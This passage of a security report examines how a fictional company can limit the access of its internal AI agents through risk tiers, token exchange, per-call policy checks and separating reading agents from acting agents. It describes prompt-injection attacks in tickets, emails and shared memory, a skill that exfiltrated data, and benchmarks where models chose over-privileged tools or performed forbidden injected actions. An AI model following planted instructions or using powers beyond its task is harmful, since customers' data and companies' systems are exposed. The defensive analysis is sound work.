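ASD's ACSC and its partners say in their guidance that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to sensitive data. This rule is stricter than anything in OWASP's list. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency that co-wrote the guidance, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies also recommend asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Quayside, for example, could sort many of its tickets with a drop-down menu on the support form.

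Almost every internal agent at Quayside breaks the low-risk rule. The agencies apparently don't expect everyone to follow it, because in the same document they recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement from several agents and approval from a human. An auditor could treat the rule as the default and ask an agent's owner to justify any exception in writing.

The guidance also gives a reason to include activity logs among the assets. In another of its scenarios, an attacker uses a procurement agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that a compromised agent can't remove the evidence.

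The agencies advise using the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but warn that existing frameworks may not cover attacks unique to agents. They also recommend studying how the parts of a system interact, because a system can fail even when every part works. Snyk gives an example with two agents that manage document access. One grants a contractor access to a confidential report after about two seconds. The other correctly revokes it about 1.7 seconds later, after the contractor has downloaded the report. Snyk chose the delays to make the gap visible. Quayside's access agent would have the same weakness if it granted access first and left the policy check to another program.

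### Rules for the top tier

The top tier is for systems that a company protects as strictly as its administrator accounts. OpenAI suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something independent has to make another decision. This is a better basis for a tier than the agent's usual work, because an attacker won't keep to the usual work. An agent belongs in the top tier if its effective access meets any of three conditions:

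- It can read records about more than 1% of customers or staff without a separate check on each request.
- It can read or use working credentials for systems outside its task.
- It can grant access, or change the permissions, instructions or tools of any agent, including itself.

The 1% figure is a judgement, and a company that holds medical records would need a lower one. Human approval of an agent's messages doesn't exempt the agent from the first condition because, as OpenAI points out, approval can stop a message from being sent but can't undo a read of sensitive data or prevent disclosure by another route.

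An agent's tier depends on the harm a successful attack would cause. Exposure to outsiders is deliberately not a condition, because it affects how likely an attack is. A company can still use exposure to decide which agents to fix first.

A top tier that includes every agent is useless, because a security team can't give all of them special attention. The conditions may seem too broad at Quayside, where four of the five agents meet at least one. The abuse agent meets none, assuming the messaging system lets it open only conversations with an open report. With 3,000 such conversations at a time, it can read the messages of at most 6,000 customers, or 0.6% of the total.

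| Rank | Agent | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access agent | Top tier: can grant access to other systems | Top tier: granting access is its job |
| 2 | Data agent | Top tier: can read every customer's orders, payments and account details | Top tier: staff ask questions about all of them |
| 3 | Log agent | Top tier: can read logs for every account and a database password in them | Top tier until Quayside also removes personal data from the logs |
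| 4 | Ticket agent | Top tier: can open a million order histories and call the data agent | Lower tier: can open histories only for open tickets |
| 5 | Abuse agent | Lower tier: can open only reported conversations | Lower tier |

The access agent ranks above the data agent because someone who fooled it could gain direct access to the warehouse and other systems. Quayside should still fix the ticket agent first, because any stranger can write to it and the fix removes access it doesn't need.

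The objection is right about a label that companies can apply without extra work, but it is weaker if the label brings requirements, such as a second person's approval for every change to the agent's instructions and a new threat model whenever the agent gains a tool. The ticket agent's owner can avoid those requirements by giving up the agent's access to a million order histories. The data agent's owner can't, because that agent needs the data. If Quayside still had more top-tier agents than its staff could supervise, it should switch some off or narrow their access, because moving them to a lower tier wouldn't make them safer.

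The abuse agent still needs a threat model, because a seller could try to trick it into hiding a competitor's listings. That would hurt the competitor but wouldn't expose the rest of the platform.

### A new threat or an old one

Security specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of defence or mostly the controls that companies already apply to employees. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by the chief marketing officer of the security company Mimecast, argues for the existing controls, including access reviews, procedures for departing staff and monitoring for unusual behaviour. An agent runs with an employee's access or under a service account that an employee set up, and does whatever that person failed to rule out. The article calls this the same insider risk that companies have managed for fifteen years, "with the latency taken out". It notes that two of the three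 escapes from testing in 2026 went through openings that people had left by mistake.

According to the article, though, some existing security tools transfer badly to agents. Software that prevents data leaks, for example, is designed for a person moving files at human speed. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but warn that controls designed for people don't always work for agents.

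Sotiropoulos and colleagues claim that security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions. Snyk makes a better argument for this view by drawing a contrast with SQL injection, which programmers learned to prevent by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no comparable separation, so an agent can cause a breach even when its code is correct and its permissions are valid.

NHIMG's *OWASP agentic top 10 puts identity at the center of AI risk* objects that access reviews assume whoever holds a credential behaves consistently between reviews. An agent can gather and reuse several keys and tokens within a single session, so a quarterly list of its permissions may reveal little about how it used them.

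Mimecast and Snyk are security vendors, so both sides have a commercial interest. It is more useful for an auditor to ask which failures an ordinary access review would catch. Such a review would probably have found Klue's unused credential and the unrestricted database role in the Supabase demonstration. It would also question why Quayside's ticket agent can open a million order histories. But a reviewer at ServiceNow's customer would have found nothing to remove, because the administrator had an administrator's permissions. A reviewer would also have found nothing to remove from the support engineer's permissions in the Atlassian demonstration.

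Monitoring for unusual behaviour has a similar gap. It could detect an agent that suddenly exported 100,000 records, but would probably miss a single leak that looks like routine work. A message can fool people too, but an employee asked for a stranger's address may become suspicious and tell a colleague. An instruction that fools one copy of an agent will probably work on every other copy until somebody notices.

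Existing access reviews therefore work well against access that an agent doesn't need, which accounts for much of the danger at Quayside. They do little to reduce the danger from the data agent, whose access to the whole warehouse is justified. A reviewer would approve that access every quarter without asking who can write to the warehouse, where the agent's answers can go, or which other agents will act on them.

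## Choosing whose authority the agent uses

Quayside's data agent needs access to the whole warehouse because its users collectively ask about all of it. But no single question requires all that data, and most users don't have permission to read all of it. Quayside can limit the agent's access in each session by changing whose permissions the warehouse checks when the agent sends a query.

Besides using a shared service account or delegated access, the platform could limit the agent to the overlap between its own permissions and the requester's, so that a query succeeds only if both are allowed to make it. It could also issue a short-lived credential that covers one task and then expires. In the table, $P_A$ is everything the agent's own identity may do, $P_R$ is everything the requester may do, and $T$ is the smaller set of permissions that one task needs.

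| Arrangement | Permissions in force | A junior employee asks for restricted data | An administrator's agent reads a stranger's ticket | No person is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | $P_A$ | The agent returns it | Planted text can use everything the account can reach | The agent works, with all its standing access |
| Delegated access | $P_R$ | The warehouse refuses | Planted text can use everything the administrator can reach | The agent can't work unless somebody stores an employee's login |
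| Overlap | $P_A \cap P_R$ | The warehouse refuses | Planted text can use only what the agent and the administrator can both reach | The agent can't work, for the same reason |
| Credential for one task | $T \subseteq P_A \cap P_R$ | The issuer refuses, if it checks the employee's permissions | Planted text can use only the records for that ticket | The agent works on one job at a time, with $T$ taken from $P_A$ alone |

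Delegated access protects Quayside from the junior employee but can make the stranger's ticket more dangerous. Suppose a support administrator who can open 40 systems asks the agent to handle a ticket that contains a planted instruction. With delegated access, an agent that follows the instruction can reach all 40 systems, instead of the two that its original service account can open, the tickets and the order histories. Limiting the agent to systems that both the administrator and the service account can open brings the number back to two, but the agent can still reach a million order histories. A credential issued for that ticket would open only the ticket and one customer's history.

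The same weakness explains why delegated access didn't stop the attack AppOmni demonstrated on ServiceNow's agents. Delegated access limits what a requester can get out of an agent, but it offers no protection when someone else's text is directing the agent.

### How the alternatives to delegated access work

Companies like shared service accounts because one installation can serve many teams and run continuously without anyone logging in. According to Wing Security's article in The Hacker News, companies often give these accounts broad permissions so that the agent can handle any request. A shared account is reasonable if everyone who can see the agent's answers is already allowed to read everything the account can read. An agent that answers questions about Quayside's public help pages would meet that condition, but none of Quayside's five internal agents does.

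Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with the employee requires the company to maintain separate permissions for the agent and check both sets on every request. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, thinks agents should have minimal privileges of their own instead of inheriting an employee's. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said at an October 2026 conference, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

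His advice works best for an agent with a narrow job. Quayside can limit the log agent to logs, so the session never includes an engineer's access to other systems. The data agent is allowed to read the whole warehouse, so the overlap removes nothing when the requester is an analyst who can also read all of it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may also act for several people within one task. If the data agent prepares a report for a team, the overlap should contain only data that every recipient is allowed to read.

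A short-lived credential needs a service to issue it. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving the agent a basic identity that proves only which software is running. When the agent proposes an action, the issuing service checks the user, the company's policy and the details of the request, and then issues a credential for that action. The service should base the credential's limits on something the model can't edit, such as the ticket number. If the model writes its own access request, planted text can make the request too broad. Surapani and colleagues identify this problem in a system that works out permissions from the wording of a task.

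Token expiry alone is weak protection against theft. The Drift thieves used stolen tokens for at least ten days, and tokens that expired after 15 minutes would have forced them to keep obtaining new ones. But the ARTEX agent in the case Microsoft reported stole data within five minutes, and Klue's attackers could have collected replacement tokens because they had put their own code in Klue's back end.

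*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by staff at the American standards agency NIST, recommends tying a token to a cryptographic key with a method called DPoP, so that a thief who copies the token also needs the key. If the thief gets both, narrow permissions still limit what they can take. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it, so Quayside should cancel the ticket agent's credential when the ticket closes.

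### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has described in unusual detail an internal agent that relies on delegated access. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) introduced it in January, when the company's data platform held over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and had more than 3,500 internal users. Employees ask questions in Slack, on a web page or in their coding tools. The agent finds suitable tables, writes and runs the queries, and returns an analysis. Tang, who heads data infrastructure, gave VentureBeat more details in March 2026. Both descriptions come from the company, and neither mentions an independent test of the access controls.

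The agent always queries data with the employee's personal token. It works only in private channels or the employee's own interface. It can write only to a temporary area of the database, which OpenAI wipes periodically and which employees can't share. Tang calls such measures "dumb guardrails" and recommends more of them. Her advice is sound because none of these three measures depends on the model recognising an attack.

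At OpenAI, Quayside's marketing trainee would not get the customers' addresses. The agent would tell her she lacked access or look for another dataset she was allowed to use. An auditor should test this fallback, because the other dataset may answer a slightly different question or contain a copy of the restricted data that somebody forgot to protect. Tang says finding the right table is the biggest problem with the agent. Employees have trouble finding tables too, which has probably hidden some permission mistakes. An agent that searches 70,000 datasets is more likely to come across them.

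Keeping answers out of public channels addresses a different gap, which is that the database checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone who will read the answer. A private channel can still include a colleague with less access, so replying only to the person who asked is safer.

The agent also reads Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages. OpenAI copies these into a search index along with their permissions, and a retrieval service checks the permissions when the agent retrieves them. If the service works correctly, a junior employee can't use the agent to read a restricted document. But when an executive uses the agent, it can read a document that a junior employee wrote, because the executive has permission to open it. If that document contains a planted instruction, the agent will read it while it has the executive's access.

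Shared memory creates the same problem. Employees can save corrections in a personal memory or a global one, and they can create and edit entries by hand. The global memory is meant to carry text from one employee's session to another's, which OpenAI's temporary database area can't do. A false or malicious entry there could affect the session of somebody with much more access than its author. An executive could also leak information the other way by saving a correction that includes a confidential figure. The agent asks before it saves anything, but an executive who wants to finish a report may not think about who else will see the entry.

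A planted instruction might cause the agent to leak data through web search, since search queries leave the company. For example, an attacker could try to make the agent include revenue figures in a query. Neither account mentions such an attack, and OpenAI may have restrictions on searches that it hasn't described.

Delegated access covers the queries that the agent runs for an employee, but part of the system runs before anyone asks a question. Every day, a separate process combines records of how staff use each table, notes by experts, and descriptions that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, derives from the company's code. Because no employee has made a request, this process has no employee token to use and must run under another identity. An auditor should find out what that identity can read, and whether employees can learn something confidential from the description of a table that they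 can't open.

Someone with permission to read each table separately should not necessarily see the combined result. Tang says that a senior leader can combine sales data, engineering metrics and product analytics in one query. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can combine several sources to infer facts that no single source discloses. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST staff Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for advice on how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is authorised to see it.

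### Recording both the agent and the requester

If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the warehouse's log shows only the employee. People were sharing logins long before they had agents. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bob can't pass on his access to a file without asking its owner, so if she is away, he may lend Carol his login. NIST reports that employees now commonly give their logins to agents, and it wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to the user or system that operates it.

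A token can name both. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard published in 2020 as RFC 8693, describes how. The agent sends the employee's token and its own to an authorization server, which checks them and issues a new one. If the marketing trainee asked the data agent about last month's orders, the new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Marketing trainee | The person the agent is acting for |
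| `act` | Data agent | The software making the request |
| `aud` | Data warehouse | The service that may accept the token |
| `scope` | Read order totals | The most that the token allows |
| `exp` | 14:15 | The time at which the token stops working |

The authorization server signs the token, so the warehouse can detect any change to these fields. The warehouse can then record the trainee and the data agent with the query. If the data agent passes the job to a charting agent, the server can issue another token with the charting agent in the `act` field and the data agent nested inside it. Under the standard, the warehouse ignores the earlier agent when it decides whether to allow a request, but an investigator can still see that it was involved.

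To limit a query to what both the trainee and the data agent are allowed to access, the warehouse has to check both sets of permissions. Naming both identities isn't enough. If the warehouse checks only the trainee's permissions, the agent has delegated access. Some databases accept only one username, so the other name may never reach the log. An auditor can test this by asking the agent a question, then checking whether both names appear with the query in the warehouse's own records.

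A log that names both the user and the agent still doesn't show who wrote the text that led to the request. In the ServiceNow attack, such a log would have correctly named the administrator and the agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend recording where content came from separately from who delegated authority to whom. Booth and colleagues also treat the origin of prompts and data separately from delegation and logging.

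### Current standards and proposals

NIST is still working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a user, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

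NIST published the ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have an identity distinct from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. To stop a confused deputy, a company needs to combine several of the principles, namely delegation, least privilege, policies separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

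The concept paper and the August post list technologies that can do part of this work:

| Technology | What it does |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity that it can prove to other services |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a token describe a particular request, instead of granting a broad permission such as "read files" |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a key, so that a copied token is not enough |
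| Transaction Tokens | A proposal for carrying the requester's identity and limits through a chain of services and agents |
| AuthZEN | Gives services a common way to ask a separate policy program whether to allow a request |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across several systems |

None of these gives a company a way to turn "sort out these tickets" into a list of permitted records. Surapani and colleagues consider this the unsolved part of delegation, because existing tokens can carry detailed limits but there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing a task.

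NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with example systems, and in November 2026 it was still inviting comments through NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" means "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that users and agents expect detailed results from identity systems that are "still maturing". An auditor can use the principles to ask questions but shouldn't expect a product to satisfy all ten. NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on 15 September for the narrower job of protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

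### A rule for choosing

A company can choose an arrangement by asking who is present and what authority that person has:

1. If an employee makes the request, use the overlap of their permissions and the agent's, in a short-lived token that names both. If the agent will read text by people with less access, limit the token to the records that the task needs.
2. If no employee is present, give the agent a credential for one task, and have ordinary software set its limits from the record that started the task.
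3. If the task needs authority that the requester lacks, get it from whoever can approve that action, and only for that action.
4. Use a shared standing account only if everyone who can see the agent's output may read everything that the account can.

Surapani and colleagues suggest choosing according to risk. They would allow low-risk reads with a narrow token, have the receiving service check medium-risk actions, and ask a person to approve payments, deletions and changes to permissions. A company can apply this rule together with the one above, because this one determines how carefully to check an action and the earlier one determines whose permissions to check.

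| Agent | Who starts the task | Whose authority it uses | What one credential allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | A customer or other outsider | Its own, for one ticket | Read the ticket and that customer's order history, and reply to the address on the account |
| Log agent | An engineer | The overlap with the engineer's | Read logs for the affected service and time |
| Abuse agent | A person making a complaint | Its own, for one report | Read the reported messages and listing, label the report, and hide that listing |
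| Data agent | An employee | The overlap with the employee's | Query tables that both may read, and reply to that employee |
| Access agent | An employee who wants access | The approver's, for one grant | Give one person one permission until a set date |

The ticket system should set the limits on the ticket agent's credential, as it does for order lookups. With delegated access, the agent would act with the authority of the requester, here the customer who sent the ticket, but an email doesn't prove who sent it.

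The log agent should also reply to the engineer directly. It currently posts its findings in a staff channel, and some people in that channel may not have permission to read the logs.

Neither delegated access nor an overlap works for the access agent, because an employee who asks for access to the payments database has no power to grant it. The permission to grant is therefore not in $P_R$ or in $P_A \cap P_R$. The agent should prepare the request, and a separate program should make the change once the approver agrees. For routine requests, a written policy could replace the approver. Either way, the agent no longer needs standing power to grant access.

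The data agent would use much the same arrangement as OpenAI's, which would stop the marketing trainee from getting the addresses. Much of the risk remains when the user is an analyst who is allowed to read the whole warehouse. An instruction planted in a customer's free-text field could still enter the analyst's session, and Quayside would have to limit individual queries and answers to contain it.

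## Limiting what the agent can read and do at each step

A credential limits what an agent can reach, but the model still chooses which tool to call and what arguments to send within that limit. Even an agent with a narrow credential can therefore fetch data that its task doesn't need. Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool the agent has chosen, what arguments the agent sends, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent receives.

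### A rule at each level

| Level | Rule for Quayside's ticket agent | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Offer only five tools: open the ticket, look up orders, set category and urgency, route, reply | Calls to the data agent, or to a tool that somebody later adds for another agent |
| Need for the call | Allow order lookups only while the ticket is waiting for an answer, and one reply to each customer message | Lookups for closed tickets, and a series of replies that leaks data in pieces |
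| Arguments | Look up only the customer on the open ticket, and reply only to the address on that customer's account | Reading another customer's orders or writing to a stranger |
| Data returned | Return the item, order date and delivery status for the past 90 days, without home addresses or payment details | Leaks of details that the answer never needed |
| Helper agents | Give a translation agent the customer's message and no tools | A helper that looks up orders or sends replies itself |

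The simplest of these restrictions is to shorten the agent's list of tools. In one scenario in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, agents with needlessly powerful tools behaved unsafely in 40% of runs. With a tighter list, they never behaved unsafely, though task success fell by 10%. Too few developers seem to restrict both tools and data. Only 9 of the 35 developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) described controlling both.

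A short list of tools doesn't help much if one of them does more than its name suggests. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found that 6,590 (about 10%) took actions that the user's task didn't authorise or require. One skill, meant to graph the user's working hours, also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect details of the user's computer. When Wu and colleagues allowed such actions only for tasks that called for them, excessive actions fell by 89%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test.

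For the second level, the ticket system should decide whether a call is necessary, using facts the model can't change. If Quayside allowed order lookups whenever the ticket's category was "missing parcel", a planted instruction could get the agent to set that category first.

The fourth level protects data the model doesn't need. The ticket agent doesn't need a customer's address to tell them that a parcel will arrive on Thursday. If the reply must include the address, the ticket system can insert it after the model has finished writing.

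Limits on individual answers can still fail when somebody combines the answers. Suppose the data agent may give marketing staff totals but not individual sellers' records. An employee asks for the total refunds paid by sellers in Leeds, which is £48,210. The employee then asks for the same total excluding sellers who joined on 3 March, which is £47,960. If only one Leeds seller joined that day, that seller paid £250 in refunds. A rule against totals for small groups wouldn't block either query, because both groups are large. To detect this, the warehouse would have to compare each query with earlier ones.

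Surapani and colleagues compare this problem to "tracker" attacks on statistical databases, but warn that the old defences don't transfer directly to agents, which draw on many changing sources. They mention query budgets, labels that follow data between tools, and human approval for sensitive results as possible approaches, though none is a settled solution.

At the fifth level, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an agent that a user has authorised only to summarise invoices. An email in the inbox contains a payment instruction. The agent passes this instruction to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the finance agent pays. The paper recommends using software, with no language model, to confirm that the authority for an action is a subset of what the delegating agent holds. That check would have stopped the payment if the first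 agent could only read. It would be too loose for Quayside's translation agent, which could receive all of the ticket agent's permissions and still pass. The translation agent's limits should be based on its own, smaller job.

### Why the model can't enforce the limits itself

Quayside could write all five rules into the ticket agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models avoid using unnecessarily powerful tools when no one is attacking them. Each of its 544 scenarios had a task and six simulated tools. Any one of the tools could complete the task, but three had broader powers than it needed. The other three each returned a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second, while the more powerful tools always worked on the first call.

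An agent failed a scenario if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that a company can run on its own machines, failed 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%.

Tool errors caused many of these failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to one after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The benchmark makes errors far more common than they would be in a working company, so its percentages are poor estimates of everyday behaviour but more useful as a warning about outages. If Quayside's order service goes down for an hour, an agent that also has an administrator's tool may start using it.

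Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably fix this. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B before and after such training. Its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its failure rate on the tool scenarios rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better. It reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0% and barely changed its scores on general tests. An agent that still chooses an overly powerful tool in about a quarter of difficult cases needs an outside limit, though. A company that rents its model may also be unable to retrain it this way.

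Most companies can at least change an agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested both changes in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. The instruction told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry tools at the same permission level before moving to a higher one. The labels in the tool descriptions gave each tool's type of access and a cost out of ten, such as "administer, cost 9/10".

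| Model | Result (% of scenarios) | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Used a powerful tool too early | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| | Finished without a powerful tool | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Used a powerful tool too early | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| | Finished without a powerful tool | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Used a powerful tool too early | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
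| | Finished without a powerful tool | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |

The labels alone often delayed the use of a powerful tool without preventing it. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once each before switching, which the benchmark doesn't count as a failure. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded. With both, the model still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios.

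Labels giving each tool's response time didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. Parkinson and colleagues recommend privilege labels as a low-overhead addition to outside enforcement. They also warn that the labels must come from a trusted source, because an attacker who could edit a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

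The choice of model matters even more when somebody is attacking the agent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%. Quayside's ticket agent handles a large volume of routine work, so the company will be tempted to use a cheap model. If it switches, its old results no longer apply.

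### Checks in ordinary code

Instructions can lead a model to make fewer bad requests, but blocking the rest requires software between the model and its tools, which companies often haven't written. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for agents in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. An auditor can make the same comparison by listing every rule containing "never" or "only" in an agent's instructions and checking whether any code enforces it.

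The popular frameworks for building agents don't provide that code by default. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were authorised. To demonstrate this, he gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated payment system. LangChain made the change because the account number had the right format.

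The frameworks' makers leave such checks to developers, so the lack of them isn't a hidden bug. Stripe's own servers may also apply checks that its public code doesn't show. An auditor who is told "we use LangChain and the agent has only five tools" can't tell from that which customers' orders the agent can look up.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. In simplified form, the rules for one Quayside ticket might be:

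```
allow   look_up_orders   when customer == 20417
allow   reply            when ticket == 88310
forbid  reply            when text contains an outside link
```

If the agent asks for the orders of customer 20418, no rule matches, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message with instructions to try something else and continue the task. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, so a reply with an outside link fails even if it concerns the right ticket.

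Nobody can write rules by hand for every question that an employee might ask. Progent can therefore have a language model write them from the user's request, before that model has seen any outside content. As the agent works, the model may propose changes. If $A(P)$ is the set of all calls that the current rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

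The new rules can't allow any call that the old ones didn't without approval, either from a person or through a setting the company chose in advance. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, checks whether a change would allow a new call.

The solver can detect an expansion of the rules but can't determine whether it is legitimate. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice requests a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read those messages and post to Slack. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, which would require permission to send email. Both requests come from text the agent read and would expand the rules, but whoever approves the changes has to accept the first and reject the second.

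Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office data. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| A model writes the rules once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| The model also updates the rules, and every expansion is automatically approved | 1.0% |
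| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

On a separate benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of the proposed rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person reviewing them would have had few decisions to make.

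The 1.0% result shows that planted text rarely led the rule-writing model to allow an attack. It doesn't show the solver's value, because the test approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Progent could not be expected to block these, because booking a hotel was the user's task.

They also compared Progent with a simpler defence in which a model selects the tools for a task and removes the others. This defence stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it could only allow or remove whole tools. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM, another research system, also filters tools, but first verifies what each tool does and then adjusts the list at every step. MiniScope organises permissions into hierarchies and limits an agent to those its task needs.

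Mellafe Zuvic argues that letting a language model write the rules is circular, because an attack that corrupts a model's request could also corrupt the limits on that request. In his system, ScopeGate, people write every rule and no model output can affect the rules. ScopeGate blocked all 48 of his prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see why earlier calls had failed, and it allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the test. These are small tests by the system's designer, but they exposed a mistake in an early version. It accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because that value is never greater than a spending limit. An auditor testing a limit should try malformed amounts as well as large ones.

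His objection is right for Quayside's ticket agent. Progent assumes the user making the request is honest, but strangers write the ticket agent's requests, so a model that derived rules from a ticket could be taking them from an attacker. Quayside should write these rules by hand and have the ticket system fill in the customer and ticket numbers. Progent also supports this through fixed rules that the model's rules can't override.

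The objection is weaker for the data agent because employees ask too many different questions for handwritten rules to be both narrow and complete. A model could reasonably write extra restrictions for each question, within a fixed outer limit, as long as the warehouse still checks the employee's permissions.

The location of a check also affects what it can enforce. Surapani and colleagues point out that a check close to the model has access to the task and the earlier steps, but other software may be able to call the tool without going through it. A check inside the order service is harder to bypass, but may receive only the agent's credential. Quayside's limit on order lookups combines the strengths of both locations, because the ticket system supplies the ticket number and the order service enforces the limit.

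Some of these systems restrict actions much more than reading. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that change or send something, and one that opens web pages and could leak data through the address. It allows the 44 without further checks, on the grounds that a planted instruction to read something does no harm until the agent changes or sends something. Progent's AgentDojo test also allowed non-sensitive reading tools in every task.

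This exemption makes sense for a personal assistant that reads its own user's mail. It would be a mistake for an internal agent with privileged read access, because the agent's answer can leak data to the requester, as it did when Quayside's marketing trainee received customers' addresses. Progent's 1.0% therefore doesn't estimate how often Quayside's data agent would show a record to the wrong employee. An auditor should ask whether the company checks the arguments of "read" calls or allows every call.

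### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Rules about arguments can't judge the meaning of free text. A reply to the right customer about the right ticket passes all of them, even if it contains false information from a planted instruction. Quayside can reduce this danger by splitting the ticket agent in two:

1. A reading agent receives the ticket. It has no tools, no access to orders and no exit, and it returns only four fields: category, urgency, language and order number.
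2. Ordinary code rejects any value that isn't on a fixed list. For the order number, the list contains only the orders of the customer on the ticket.
3. An acting agent receives the four fields, looks up the order and writes the reply. It never sees the ticket.

Suppose there are 8 categories, 3 levels of urgency and 5 languages, and the customer has 20 orders. The order field can also be empty, so it has 21 possible values. The reading agent can then send

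$$8 \times 3 \times 5 \times 21 = 2{,}520$$

different messages, or about 11 bits of information. An attacker who takes complete control of the reading agent can choose any of the 2,520, but none of them contains an instruction or names another customer. Adding a free-text "summary" field would remove this protection, because the attacker could write the summary. An auditor should look for such fields, since developers have an obvious reason to add one when the fixed fields lose something important.

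The split doesn't stop an attacker from choosing false values. A seller could have a trivial complaint marked urgent or sent to the fraud team. If the acting agent can issue refunds, the category "parcel never arrived" may be enough for a dishonest customer to get one. Decisions like these should depend on Quayside's own records, such as the courier's delivery scan, not only on the category.

Text written by strangers can also reach the acting agent through the listing titles in order histories, so the order service should return a product number instead, and the ticket system should insert the title into the finished reply. The two agents must not share memory, because the reading agent's notes could carry an instruction to the acting agent. Some tickets won't fit any category, and Quayside would have to send those to a person.

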